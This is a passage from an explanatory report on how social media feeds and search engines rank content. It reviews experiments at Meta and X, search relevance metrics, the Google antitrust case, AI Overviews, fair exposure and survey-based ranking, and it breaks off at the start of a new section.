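The feed that Guess and colleagues treated as usual differed somewhat from Facebook's normal feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around this time to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper did not report these changes. Using a separate set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about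 24% after election day and stayed lower until March 2021.

Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked Facebook feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in place throughout the experiment, the ranked feed without them would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, roughly half the reported gap. The changes seem to have covered only the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, in which case more of the gap would remain. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge in false stories after the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

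So the ranked feed probably contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one even in normal times, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported. The null result on attitudes is also harder to generalise, because for about half the experiment the chronological feed was compared with a ranked feed that Meta had changed to limit untrustworthy content more than usual.

Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could improve its feed while researchers are studying it and change it back afterwards. The election is enough to explain what Meta did in 2020. But outsiders still don't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect, so they can't adjust the results to account for them.

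### Turning ranking on at X

Everyone in Meta's experiment had used ranked feeds before it began. If ranking had already changed their views, a few months without it might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 4,965 active American users, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without X's help, so the company had no say in the design.

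The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers for political opinions mean a shift in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
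| All these political opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the results in the first column except the last row are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. As percentages, 41% of those who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed with the chronological feed.

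Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning ranking off would not have undone this, because they would still have been following these accounts.

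The estimated effect of turning on ranking comes from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had deliberately avoided the default feed. They were older and better educated than the other participants. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality, and people who like to control what they see might react differently when they lose that control. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly changed among Democrats.

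The conservative shift is a clear example of an effect that individual feedback doesn't record, though whether it is good or bad depends on one's politics. People used X more and reported no change in their well-being, so nothing in their behaviour would have alerted the company. The shift could also have happened without anyone intending it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that X was promoting engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time. In another country the same objective could favour the left. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a deliberate choice by X's owner.

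### How the results fit together

The experiments at Meta and X conflict less than they appear to. Neither found that switching ranking off changed political attitudes, and neither found any effect on affective polarization. But only the X study could also test the effect of switching ranking on.

Gauthier and colleagues think that lasting changes in whom people follow explain Meta's null result. By 2020, Facebook users had spent years adding friends, pages and groups with the help of ranking, and posts from these still filled their chronological feeds. This would also explain why leaving a platform sometimes has effects that switching to a chronological feed does not. People who left Facebook for a month in 2018 became less polarised on one measure. In 2020, leaving Facebook somewhat reduced support for Trump, though the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had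 set in advance.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Facebook, and there are other possible explanations. Politics made up about half of what the X study's participants saw, but only a small fraction of what people see on Facebook. The two platforms also have different owners and ranking formulas. Timing may matter too, because voters in the last weeks of a presidential campaign have mostly made up their minds. The X study asked about an unfolding war and a new criminal case, and opinions on these are probably easier to change than loyalty to a party.

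Platforms that keep some users on a chronological feed for years could learn more by turning on ranking for half of them and tracking whom they follow.

### The case that ranking gets too much blame

Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Even the shift of 0.12 standard deviations in opinions on X is small by the usual rule of thumb. An impartial reader of these experiments might conclude that critics have exaggerated the effects of ranking.

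In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, a result that supports neither the company nor its critics. Instagram later found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but also had no effect on well-being.

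The amount of harmful content that most people see is also easy to overestimate. Research on misinformation generally finds that the average user sees little of it. A small group with strong motives to look for it accounts for most of the exposure, and many of them would presumably find it without a ranking algorithm. Affective polarization in the United States had been growing for about twenty years before social media existed, so ranking cannot have started it.

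This is good evidence against the strongest claims, such as that changing a feed's order for a few months would make Americans noticeably less hostile to one another. The way the experiments work makes them much weaker evidence about what ranking has done to society.

### What experiments on individuals miss

Nearly all of these studies change one person's feed and no one else's. Suppose ranking has made people 10 points more hostile on some scale. Two of those points come from the order of posts in each person's own feed, and eight come from living among people who have learned to write nastier posts and repeat them in conversation. Switching one person to a chronological feed removes only the two points. The other eight affect the treatment and control groups equally, so the comparison leaves them out. The experiment would correctly measure an effect of 2 points, but a reader who took this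 for the total effect of ranking would underestimate it by a factor of five.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Posts that creators have written to suit the ranking also reach chronological feeds, which Milli and colleagues mention as a limit of their own comparison on Twitter. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that Meta's experiments therefore do not directly test perhaps the most robust criticism of social media, that optimising for engagement gives people a reason to produce divisive content.

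There is direct evidence that changing everyone's situation at once can give a different answer from changing one person's. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared how users would value other social apps if they alone left TikTok and if a ban removed everybody. The other apps gained more value under a ban, presumably because people's friends would be moving to them too. In some cases, the two methods gave different results about which apps were substitutes for TikTok. The study measured the value of apps, not political attitudes, but the same problem arises wherever the effect of a service depends on who else is using it.

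An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Suppose a ranking change lowers well-being by half a standard deviation, a substantial harm, for 2% of users and doesn't affect the rest. The average drop is then 0.01 standard deviations, and by the rule of thumb for launch tests, detecting it would take about 160,000 people in each group. Facebook's survey of 100,000 would probably have been too small to detect it. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they often see large differences by country, age or how heavily people use the product, though others said such differences were rare.

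Small effects on everyone can matter as well. Suppose hostility to the other party follows a bell curve and ranking raises it by 0.05 standard deviations for everyone. The average person moves from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to the 52nd, which neither they nor their friends would notice. But the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.28% to 2.56%. Among 250 million adults, that is about 700,000 more people with extreme hostility.

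Slow changes are especially easy to miss. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested newly designed rankings, puts the growth in American affective polarization at about 0.6 degrees a year on a 100-degree scale. Even if ranking caused all of that growth, it would amount to only about 0.07 degrees over six weeks, which none of these experiments could have detected.

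Critics should draw only limited conclusions from this, because 0.05 is roughly the largest effect a typical ranking change has, and the true effect may be zero. Repeated small effects may add up over the years, but they may also wear off as people get used to a feed. Benefits are as hard to detect as harms, so an experiment too small to rule out damage to society can't rule out an improvement either.

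A company can act on harm that falls on a few people without settling these questions first. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce how much "unhealthy" content the most exposed 5% of users saw, rather than the average for all users.

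## Search ranking: relevance, clicks and revenue

Most of the evidence so far comes from feeds, which have to predict what people want, whereas a search engine has a query. When someone types "infant paracetamol dose", another person can work out what they need and judge whether a page provides it. The usual objective in search is therefore relevance, meaning how well a result meets the need behind the query, and a company can measure it without relying on the searcher's behaviour.

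This works better for some queries than for others. In *Search Engine Revenue from Navigational and Brand Advertising*, Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues use a common scheme that sorts queries into three types: navigational queries, which people use to reach a site they already know, queries that seek information, and queries that lead to a purchase or other transaction. A search for "instagram" has one obviously correct first result, but two reasonable people might rank the same ten pages differently for "is fluoride dangerous".

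### How relevance becomes a number

Google pays thousands of people to rate search results using a handbook it publishes. The raters judge how well each result meets the searcher's needs, on a scale from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets", and separately judge the quality of the page. The handbook sets a higher standard when bad information could damage someone's health, finances or safety. Google says it uses the ratings to decide whether a proposed change to the ranking is an improvement, and that they don't move individual pages up or down.

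These instructions bring Google's objective closer to a social goal than anything in the feed formulas. Raters who follow the handbook should give a page credit for being right about vaccines, which isn't counted in a score built from likes and replies.

Engineers then need one score for a whole list of results. The standard formula is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen developed in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002). In a common form it is:

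DCG = Σ (relevance of the result at rank i ÷ log₂(i + 1))

The divisor is 1 at rank 1, about 1.58 at rank 2 and 2 at rank 3, so a result in third place counts half as much as it would in first. Suppose a search for a child's paracetamol dose returns three results. Raters give a 3 to a health service's dosing table, a 2 to a news article that gives part of the answer, and a 0 to a shop selling thermometers.

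| Order of grades | Calculation | DCG | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 3 + 1.26 + 0 | 4.26 | 1.00 |
| 3, 0, 2 | 3 + 0 + 1 | 4.00 | 0.94 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 + 1.26 + 1.5 | 2.76 | 0.65 |

Putting the shop second lowers the score only slightly, while putting it first lowers it by about a third. The size of each penalty depends on the discount, which assumes how quickly people stop reading, and on the grades, which depend on the criteria in the raters' handbook. DCG also credits each result separately, so ten copies of one good article would get a perfect score. A rater with a few minutes and no medical training may well give high marks to a confident but inaccurate page.

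### Clicks and position bias

Raters can cover only a tiny share of queries. For the rest, Google records which results people click, how long they hover over a result, and whether and how quickly they return to the results page, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the search antitrust case *United States v. Google*. One internal document gives the reasoning: "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good."

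Google's Navboost system memorises which pages people clicked after each query. Google trains it on 13 months of data, which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need more than 17 years to collect. Newer systems based on language models learn from about a billion examples, compared with up to a trillion for older systems, and can handle queries that nobody has typed before. Google's engineers testified in 2023 that these systems had not replaced Navboost, partly because deep learning systems are much harder to understand and Google wanted to keep some control over its ranking.

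Clicks depend heavily on where a result appears, a problem known as position bias. In the browsing records that Gleason and colleagues collected from a panel of Americans in 2020, 69.4% of clicks went to the top four positions. This is partly because the better results are at the top, but eye-tracking studies have consistently found that people scan a results page from top to bottom, so many of them never look at the lower results.

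The usual correction treats a click as two steps, in which the searcher first looks at a result and then decides whether to click it:

P(click) = P(look) × P(click, having looked)

Dividing the click rate by the chance of a look gives the quantity the engineers want.

| Rank | Searchers who look | Searchers who click | Clicks ÷ looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 10% | 3% | 0.30 |

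The result at rank 1 gets more than twice as many clicks as the one at rank 5, but people who see the result at rank 5 are three times as likely to click it, so the correction reverses their order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2017) showed in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* how to train a ranking system with this correction, by weighting each click by one divided by the probability that the user looked at the result. A click at rank 5 then counts as 10 clicks and a click at rank 1 as about 1.4.

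A company can estimate the chance that a searcher looks at each position by swapping results between positions for a small share of searches and measuring how many clicks the same page gains or loses. An error in this estimate can change how two results compare. If 30% of searchers really looked at rank 5, the two results would tie at 0.10. The two-step model also assumes that people judge a result the same way at every position, but many probably click the top result because they trust the search engine to put the best one first.

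Even after a perfect correction for position bias, clicks measure only which results attract searchers. If the result at rank 5 has the title "The cure your doctor is hiding", the correction will move it up. Google's record of how quickly people return to the results helps catch pages that disappoint, but a reader who believes a false page has no reason to go back and try another.

### When Google made its results worse

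The antitrust case also produced unusual evidence about the link between relevance and money. For about three months in 2020, Google deliberately weakened large parts of its ranking, such as Navboost and the system that handles synonyms, to test the effect. These changes lowered quality by one point on Google's internal IS scale, which is based on human ratings. This was a substantial loss, since removing Wikipedia from the search engine entirely would lower the score by about half a point.

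Worldwide search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%. The US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that a "significant quality depreciation" at Google "would not result in a significant loss of revenues". Later in the opinion, it made the stronger statement that the study showed Google "would not lose search revenue".

The first statement is a fair reading of the percentages, but the second is too strong. Google earned over $146 billion from search advertising in 2021, and 0.66% to 0.99% of that is roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, an amount any company would notice. Three months is also a short time for people to discover that their search engine has got worse and change a long-standing habit. Pandu Nayak, a Google executive, testified that a much larger drop in quality might drive away disproportionately more people. Because revenue fell, the study does not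 support the suspicion that Google profits from bad results.

It does show that revenue is a very insensitive measure of quality. If the relationship is roughly linear, a change that made results worse by a twentieth of a point would reduce revenue by less than 0.05%, a drop that is easy to miss in a short test. A company that chose its ranking by revenue could accept many such changes in a row. Google can avoid this because it has a separate measure of quality.

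Revenue is probably even less informative about the quality of results for the queries that matter most to society. Most searches carry no adverts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). If results about vaccines or voting rules got worse but results for running shoes did not, revenue might hardly change.

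Adverts can also earn money without making a page more relevant. Gleason and colleagues estimate that 28–36% of Google's search revenue came from adverts on searches that named a particular site or brand. Companies often buy these adverts to stop competitors from taking the top spot, so someone searching for Instagram could see a paid link to Instagram directly above the free one. In an earlier experiment, eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name, and free links replaced 99.5% of the lost traffic. For Edmunds.com, a much smaller brand, free links replaced less than half, so some of these adverts bring in visitors who would not otherwise have come.

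The court found that when Google changes its search engine, it does not consider whether users will go to other specific providers. But the same opinion contains evidence that Google cares about quality. In 2017, Google compared its speed with Bing's on popular queries and found that Bing's first result arrived sooner 98% of the time. It started a project to catch up, which succeeded.

### The remedies and the appeals

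The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, chiefly by paying Apple and others more than $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 the court banned such exclusive deals but did not force Google to sell its Chrome browser (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025, *Judge rules Google must share some search data*). The court explained in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment that December, that Google must share some search data with qualifying competitors and supply them with search results and text adverts. Companies that make AI chatbots can qualify.

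Google must give competitors a single snapshot of data from its index (its database of web pages) and some of the click and query data it uses to improve results. The remedies don't specify what Google should optimise, but better rivals would in theory give it a stronger incentive to maintain quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that the judge cut back the data-sharing proposals so far that they may not work.

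Giving Microsoft Google's click and query data might have only a limited effect on market shares, as Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. The researchers also paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, after which 33% preferred to keep using it, which suggests many people had underestimated Bing. But competition rewards only the kinds of quality that searchers can recognise, such as speed, and people looking up a medical question often can't tell which answer is right.

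Google and the US Department of Justice have both appealed. Google maintains that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The department wants the appeals court to reconsider a ban on payments for default placement. The trial judge rejected that ban because it might harm companies such as browser makers. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

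### Publishers write for the ranking

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means designing pages so that they rank higher. Much of it also helps readers, who benefit from clear titles and fast pages. But publishers also began to buy and swap links once they knew that Google's founders originally treated a link to a page as a sign of its quality. This made links a less reliable sign of quality, an example of Goodhart's law.

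For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimised for search engines, showed more signs of low-quality text, and contained more affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader buys something. Only a small share of product reviews on the web use such links, but most of those in the search results did. Google's results improved noticeably when it changed its ranking to demote spam, but most of these improvements were short-lived.

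Reviews are close to a worst case, because every visitor is a possible sale. The study can't show that search results in general have become worse, and one year of data can't support the popular belief that they were much better a decade ago. Google's results also improved somewhat over the period. Google later estimated that its March 2024 changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%.

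### Partisan news and false stories

*Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) tested the common worry that search engines, like feeds, steer people towards news that suits their politics. Around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the results Google showed them, the results they clicked, and the other sites they visited. In both years, they chose more unreliable news, and more news that matched their own politics, than Google had shown them.

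This is good evidence against the idea that Google's ranking was the main source of partisan news for these people. It also suggests that Google was not simply following their clicks, which would have made the results more partisan. But Google's results depend on what people type, so they already reflect some of the searchers' own choices. The researchers also rated whole news sites, so their ratings would miss a misleading article on a reliable site.

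A search engine that shows mostly reliable sources overall can still fail people when they need it most. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether recent news articles were true, and encouraged some of them to search online first. Searching made people about 19% more likely to believe a false article. The effect appeared in all five experiments and was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources.

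The way people searched seems to explain part of this. When they searched with the false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site among the top results, compared with 21% of other searches. Few reliable outlets write about an invented story, especially in its first days, so the pages that best match its wording are often copies of it. These pages are relevant by the usual standard, because nothing in the query showed that the searcher wanted to know whether the story was true.

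Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources. It made people more likely to believe an article, whether true or false, when other pages seemed to support it.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found a similar problem with ordinary questions. Across 21 studies, people tended to choose search terms that fitted what they already believed. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful might search for its dangers, find pages that describe them, and remain about as convinced as before. The same thing happened with AI chatbots. Prompting people to allow for the bias did little, but people changed their minds more when the researchers altered the search engine to return broader results. Participants rated these results as about equally useful, so in this case a ranking could serve a social goal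 without becoming much less useful to the people searching.

### AI answers above the results

Google now puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the results for many searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts the number of monthly users at 2.5 billion and points out that the feature shifts the work of choosing and judging sources from the searcher to Gemini, Google's AI model. A single answer may hide disagreements between sources that a searcher could notice in a list of links.

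In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) checked the answers to 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. They compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page above the other results. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time, so at least one was presumably wrong or incomplete. Both scored highly for relevance, but only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets included medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor.

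Not every question about babies needs a warning, so the target for answers with safeguards should be below 100%. But high relevance with few safeguards is what one would expect if the system's designers had mainly measured whether it answers the question. The newer feature was not worse in every respect, since the audit also found that AI Overviews linked to commercial sources less often than featured snippets did.

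AI answers also affect the clicks that search engines learn from. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger them.

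When a search engine answers with an AI summary, a searcher who gets a good answer and one who believes a bad answer may both leave without clicking. Click data then doesn't show which answers were good, so human ratings become more important. Fewer clicks also mean fewer visitors for the publishers whose pages the AI summarises, which gives them less reason to write new ones.

### Fair exposure

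All these measures assess how well a ranking serves the searcher, but rankings also affect people who want to be found, such as job applicants, small shop owners or musicians. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, show how to include these people's interests in the objective. A result's exposure is how likely people are to look at it, which depends on its rank. The system still maximises relevance, but with a constraint on how much exposure each group receives.

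In an example close to theirs, an employer's search returns six candidates with relevance scores from 0.82 down to 0.77 in steps of 0.01. The top three are men and the bottom three are women. If exposure falls with rank as the DCG discount does, ordinary ranking gives the following averages.

| | Average relevance | Average exposure, ranked by relevance | Average exposure, with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
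| Men | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Women | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The men are about 4% more relevant but get 82% more exposure. One version of the constraint requires exposure to be proportional to relevance. No single order of the six candidates can achieve this, so the system varies the order between searches. It could put the three men first in 53% of searches and the three women first in the rest. This would reduce average DCG by only about 0.5%, because the candidates are almost equally relevant.

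The constraint reduces ranking quality more when the groups' scores are further apart. Suppose every man scored 0.8 and every woman 0.4, and a stricter version of the constraint required equal exposure for both groups. The system would then put each group first half the time, and average DCG would fall by about 9%.

Critics can object that searchers get less relevant results without having agreed to it. For example, an employer who wants to see the best candidate first will sometimes see the fourth-best first instead. The objection is weak when relevance scores differ by 0.01, because no relevance model is that accurate, but strong when the differences are large and real.

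More seriously, the proportional version takes the relevance scores as given. If the model learned from the choices of employers who overlooked women, its scores for women will be too low, and the constraint will give them too little exposure. Equal exposure avoids this by ignoring the scores, but it also ignores real differences in relevance. And few people would want a search about measles to give equal exposure to sites for and against vaccination, so someone still has to decide which groups are entitled to fair exposure, and for which queries.

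## Measuring what users value more directly

Google can pay strangers to judge its search results because they can roughly infer from the query what the searcher needed. A feed has no query, and a stranger can't tell whether a video was a good use of someone else's time. To find out, companies have to ask the user or find better evidence in the user's behavior. Both methods still target the user's own good, but aim to measure it better than clicks and watch time do.

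### The workshop behind much of the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about these methods comes from the one-day workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up. The organisers drafted 20 propositions in advance, and the 18 participants spent eight hours discussing them and looking for consensus. Afterwards, ten authors, some of whom worked at Pinterest or LinkedIn, paired each conclusion with whatever public evidence they could find.

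This let people who had run the experiments describe the results without naming their employer, but it also means outsiders can't check many of the claims. The evidence behind a phrase like "several platforms" may be anything from large experiments to shared impressions. Companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably keener on them than most, and the write-up opens with a stated belief in their "unrealized potential". Much of the public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, so it reflects one company's experience more than the industry's.

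### Asking about single posts

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item-level surveys. Predicted survey answers get a weight in the value function, as predicted clicks and likes do.

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five. Its engineers train a model on most of these responses to predict ratings, and use the rest to check its predictions.

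*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, the 2019 paper on YouTube's ranking, divides the model's predictions into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. A like usually counts as engagement, so this was only a partial departure from ranking by engagement. The system multiplies the weighted predictions, whereas X adds them.

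Multiplying predicted minutes by predicted stars, instead of adding them, makes it harder for long viewing to compensate for low satisfaction. Suppose one video is predicted to hold people for ten minutes and earn one star, and another is predicted to hold them for two minutes and earn five. Multiplying gives both videos a score of 10, while adding gives the first 11 and the second 7.

In live tests, a better model raised survey ratings by about 3% and time spent on recommended videos by about 0.5%, which shows that better predictions can improve both measures at once. Because the old model also predicted satisfaction, the tests didn't measure the effect of adding satisfaction to the objective. YouTube has since deployed a system that learns how to turn such predictions into a list of recommendations. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes this system as directly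 maximising long-term user satisfaction, but people at the company still have to decide what counts as satisfaction.

Prediction is the weak point of these systems. The correlation between predicted and actual answers is typically only about 0.2, so a model's predictions stay close to the average. If half of all answers are "yes", the model will typically give about two thirds of posts a probability between 40% and 60%. Predicted clicks may differ tenfold between posts, so the predicted survey answer will rarely change the ranking unless the company gives it a large weight.

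Better models can't remove all of this weakness, because people's answers are inconsistent. If people rated the same videos twice and their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect model's predictions could not have a correlation above about 0.7 with their answers. Several platforms also found that a single survey model worked better for some subjects than others, so they might need more survey answers about politics, say, than about cats.

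### Meta's interest survey

The most detailed public results come from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Engineers reweight the answers to correct for who receives the survey and who ignores it, then label each one a match or a mismatch. A small model learns to predict this label from the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. The value function then uses the small model's output to boost likely matches modestly and demote likely mismatches.

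Meta compared this model with the rules it had been using to guess people's interests.

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos counted as matches, so a rule that called every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The figures also imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the new model's classifications and people's answers, compared with 0.14 for the old rules. The new model's correlation is well above the 0.2 reported at the workshop, but its classifications are still far from reliable for any one video.

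Meta then tested the survey model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved, but its announcement gives no figure. The test is a first piece of clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps. There was none in 2024, although several platforms had told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention.

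The rise in survey ratings is the least surprising result, because the engineers had trained the model to predict those ratings. The engagement figure shows that asking people what interests them can also serve the company. Neither result measures whether people were better off for watching more. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, might truthfully answer that a diet video matched their interests. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by only 0.34%, so matching people's interests better did little to reduce content that might harm others.

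### What the wording changes

Workshop participants had often found large differences between people's answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and to whether it would make people angry, and similar differences between liking a post and thinking it is good for the world. Rating scales are also a problem because most people choose 4 or 5 out of 5. "Worth your time" is a standard so easy to meet that it barely separates decent posts from excellent ones. YouTube once responded with a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

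A company can also word a survey question to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question whose answers it can use to justify a more controversial demotion. Users would then appear to have endorsed a policy they were never asked about.

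Even so, asking users whether a post is worth their time can sometimes help other people. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of users' answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Surveys work badly when people are pleased with something false or harmful. YouTube gives the example of viewers who are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. The people who answer also chose to watch. When YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time", Fortune (2019) pointed out that fans of Logan Paul, a star whose clips troubled advertisers, would typically give him glowing survey responses.

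### Quality scores and the length of an experiment

Platforms partly cover this gap with quality scores. At YouTube, human evaluators judge, for example, whether a video delivers what it promises and whether the speaker has a good reputation, and a model extends their judgements to every video. YouTube promotes news videos with high scores and demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching those it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

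When YouTube lowered the ranking of popular videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. In YouTube's own account, which probably describes the same change, the gain was 0.5% over two and a half months. Both accounts come from Cristos Goodrow, the executive in charge of the ranking system.

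Facebook tested the same idea in reverse with an experiment that used fewer quality scores. Activity was up after a month but down after two years. The scores for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist to show adverts, made the most difference.

A change can raise activity in the short run and lower it in the long run. Suppose that clickbait makes each visit 0.45% longer from the first day, but also disappoints people, so that the number of visits falls by 0.05% every month. Total activity is then up 0.4% after one month, which is what Facebook saw. The gain disappears after nine months, and after two years activity is down 0.75%.

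A two-week launch test would find a clear gain. By then visits would have fallen by only about 0.025%, and detecting a drop that small takes 16 times as many users as detecting one of 0.1%. A company that launches hundreds of changes a year based on such tests could gradually make its feed worse even though every test looked like a success.

Running every test for three months would have been enough for YouTube's change but perhaps not for Facebook's, and a company can't know in advance how long people will take to react. It could keep a holdout group for years and review old decisions against it, or decide beforehand how much short-term engagement it will give up for a given gain in quality.

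Two experiments are weak evidence that improving quality benefits companies in the long run, especially since companies have more reason to publicise cases where doing the right thing was profitable. Participants at the workshop generally believed that many quality scores increase long-term retention, and most platforms give these scores substantial weight, which is some further evidence. But some scores may reduce use permanently, and a company would then need another reason to keep them.

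### Controls and defaults

Quality scores apply one standard to everybody. Controls such as "see less like this" or a list of muted words let people set their own, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users did anything beyond choosing whom to follow. Prompting people or putting the control on every post can help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold.

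An internal Meta document from 2021, made public in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, shows how much the default matters. When people had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Hiding like counts changes the display rather than the ranking, but people probably treat ranking settings much the same way.

About a third of these users seem to have accepted Meta's default. The other 65% switched the counts back on, which suggests that many people will use a control if they dislike the default enough and can find the switch. A ranking menu that hardly anyone opens is therefore weak evidence about whether people like their feed. Users may be content, or they may not know the menu exists. Young users told Meta that changing their notification settings was "overwhelming".

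Controls can still help people who never use them if a model learns from the people who do. According to a 2022 analysis, Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But the company used signals such as taps on the X in a post's corner to predict which posts a user would dislike, and added the prediction to the ranking. Its measure of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, its measure of whether they led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%, and the amount of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

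Negative feedback is valuable partly because it can show that people don't want more of what they watched. Participants in a study by the non-profit Mozilla described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they did not want YouTube to recommend again, even though those videos would have counted as successes in training a model on watch time.

Because negative feedback is rare, a small group can distort it. People on Twitter have reported posts to promote a cause or their own account, and an organised campaign can do the same to bury a rival's posts. Some platforms therefore limit how much such signals count and have explored giving each user a trust score.

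Some workshop participants hoped that AI assistants would let people describe the feed they want in their own words, but noted that people who won't press a button may not write a description either.

### Inferring value from several behaviours

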